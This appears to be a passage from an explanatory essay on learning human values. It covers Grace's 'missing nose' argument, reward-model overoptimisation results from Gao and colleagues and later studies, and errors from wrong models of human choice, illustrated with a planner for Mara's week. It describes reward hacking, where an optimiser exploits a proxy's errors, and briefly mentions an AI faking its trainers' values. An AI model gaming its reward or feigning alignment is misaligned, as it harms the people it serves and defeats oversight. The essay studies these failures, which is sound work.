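Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that their conclusion is counterintuitive, but they think most plausible moral views lead to it. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, for example, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Their claim is still weaker than Yudkowsky's, because he warned of futures with almost no value, while a future with 3 percent of the best possible value could be wonderful to live in.

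### Small errors and missing noses

Katja Grace distinguishes small errors from complete omissions. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she notes that Yudkowsky's examples each leave out one component of value entirely. She compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look human. A person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. But programs that learn from many photographs almost never produce faces without noses, and she expects a system that learns values from many examples to make similarly small mistakes.

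Mara's week supports this distinction. Suppose the machine's model includes all four activities but gives music a weight of 0.9 when it should be 1. The machine will plan about 8.5 hours of music and 10.5 hours of each of the other three activities, and Mara will lose only 0.1 percent of the best possible total. If the model gives music a weight of 0, the machine will plan no music, and she will lose about 13 percent.

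Grace also points out that human values span a range, because people differ from each other and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how she happened to reflect. If an AI's values fell within this range, the result might be no worse than leaving the future to another human. The question is therefore how close an AI's values must be to human ones, and nobody knows the answer. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

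Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already answers her objections, or that a slight change to the argument avoids them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* includes the reply that even similar human values can lead to very different outcomes under strong optimisation. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most practical questions today, but with enough power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. This example still fits Grace's account, because negative utilitarianism gives happiness a weight of zero and so leaves out a part of the classical view entirely.

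A better reply concerns how the system uses what it has learned. A program that generates faces is meant to produce typical ones, rather than search for the image that some judge would rate as most face-like. When Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune ran searches of that kind in 2015, they found images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects. The network had been accurate on ordinary photographs. It made these errors on images unlike those it was trained on, and the search steered towards such images.

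### When the model fits too much

A model with too many parts creates such errors by fitting accidents in the data. Suppose a learner has 2,100 weights to set and has seen Mara make 500 choices, 25 of them by mistake. With more weights than choices, it can nearly always find a setting that reproduces all 500, including the mistakes. To reproduce the mistakes, it may have to treat her as preferring whichever option is on the left of the screen.

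Optimisation makes this worse because a learner that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. If 1,000 plans are all worth 5 to Mara, and the learner's estimates are typically wrong by about 1 in either direction, the plan with the highest estimate will seem to be worth about 8.2.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized answers to score highly on a smaller model and scored the same answers with the gold model. As they optimized harder, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

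One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the small model liked best. For this method, the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model and its training data. The distance d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual ones. The gold score is highest at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best formula was d(α − β log d).

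The small models must have made larger or more systematic errors on unusual answers, because simple random errors can't explain the fall in true reward. If a small model's score were the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise followed bell curves with the same spread, the true reward would rise half as much as the score, but it would never fall.

Gao and colleagues found that, when trained on the same 90,000 comparisons, reward models with up to 3 billion parameters held up better against optimisation than models with a few million. This is probably because the larger networks had already learned more about language, so they had less to learn from the comparisons. The harmful parts of a model are those that neither the data nor the network's earlier training determines, and a small network may have many of them.

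*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as an answer's length. People often prefer somewhat longer answers, but a model that exaggerates this preference will write answers that are much too long. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation persists across all the main training methods.

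The newest measurements concern how much data a given amount of optimisation needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing the best of many answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the expected gain can't exceed

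σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a particular question. They also prove that a well-designed method can come within a constant factor of this limit.

With p at 1 and no limit on K, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow at most 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data thus raises the maximum gain by less than 40 percent. The formula also implies that developers should limit how hard they optimise, letting K grow only as fast as the logarithm of M. If K is smaller, they miss improvements that their data could support, and if it is larger, they risk exploiting errors.

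The assumption that rewards are independent is unrealistic, because a person who likes one polite answer will probably like another. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. But as in 2022, a reward model replaced people, so the experiment can't account for any differences between the gold model's scores and what people want.

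### Wrong assumptions about behaviour

A learner can also add false values because its model of how people choose has too few parts. For example, it might interpret Mara's mistake about visiting hours as a dislike of her friend.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that one can't tell from behaviour which theory of planning is right. In papers published in 2023 and 2024, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked how much damage the wrong theory does. Some mistakes are harmless, such as assuming the wrong β in the noisily rational formula, where β multiplies every reward and represents how consistently a person chooses the better option. The learner's inferred rewards are then all too large or too small by the same factor, but their order is still correct.

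Mistakes about how people discount the future are more serious. Suppose seeing her friend today is worth 10 to Mara, better health in ten years will be worth 20 to her then, and her discount factor is 0.9 a year. Better health is worth 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7, to her now, so she sees her friend. A learner that observes this choice but assumes a factor of 0.99 will infer that better health will be worth at most about 11 to her in ten years. If it later chooses for her between better health and something worth 15 at the same date, it will wrongly choose the option worth 15.

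Skalse and Abate proved that for some reward functions, a tiny error in the discount factor can cause a very large error in what the learner infers. They concluded that this kind of learning is highly sensitive to wrong assumptions about behaviour. These are worst-case results, and inferences about real people's rewards may be less sensitive. But a learner has no easy way to check, since its wrong theory may fit everything it has seen.

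### What each remedy can fix

Keeping some uncertainty about missing features helps mainly when the model leaves out something the person values. Suppose the machine that plans Mara's week can measure how much time she spends on exercise and music but is uncertain whether she values them. If it assigns a 50 percent chance that she values each of them as much as meals, the plan with the highest expected value gives her 16 hours each of meals and friends and 4 hours each of exercise and music. This plan is worth 12 to her, the same as the week she started with. If it assigns a 20 percent chance, its plan is worth about 10.5, still more than the 8.9 she gets from a machine that is certain she doesn't value them.

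The uncertainty has to extend to features outside the learner's list. A learner that is unsure only about the weights on meals and friends will become more confident as it sees more of her choices, but it will never consider music. Uncertainty about weights still helps against noise. For example, Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic learner avoids plans whose high scores depend on a few lucky observations.

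Asking people can correct all of these errors. If someone says "You've cancelled my choir", the learner finds out about a missing value from one sentence. More comparisons show which apparent preferences were accidents, especially comparisons of the unusual plans that the learner is about to choose. Mara can explain that she had the visiting hours wrong, so the learner needn't guess this from her behaviour. But people can't mention what they haven't thought of, and few would think to tell a machine that somebody conscious has to enjoy the future. Aouad and colleagues' formula also implies that each extra comparison helps less than the last.

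Limiting optimisation reduces the harm these errors do, but doesn't correct them. A machine that stopped at the second stage of Mara's week would have helped her, even though its model left out exercise and music. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising a language model for moving too far from its original answers had the same effect as stopping early. However, the limit also blocks improvements when the learner's model is right.

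It is also hard to know where to stop. The proxy for Mara's week rises at every stage, from 4 to 8.9, so it doesn't show when her life starts to get worse. To find out, the machine would have to ask her how the week had gone.
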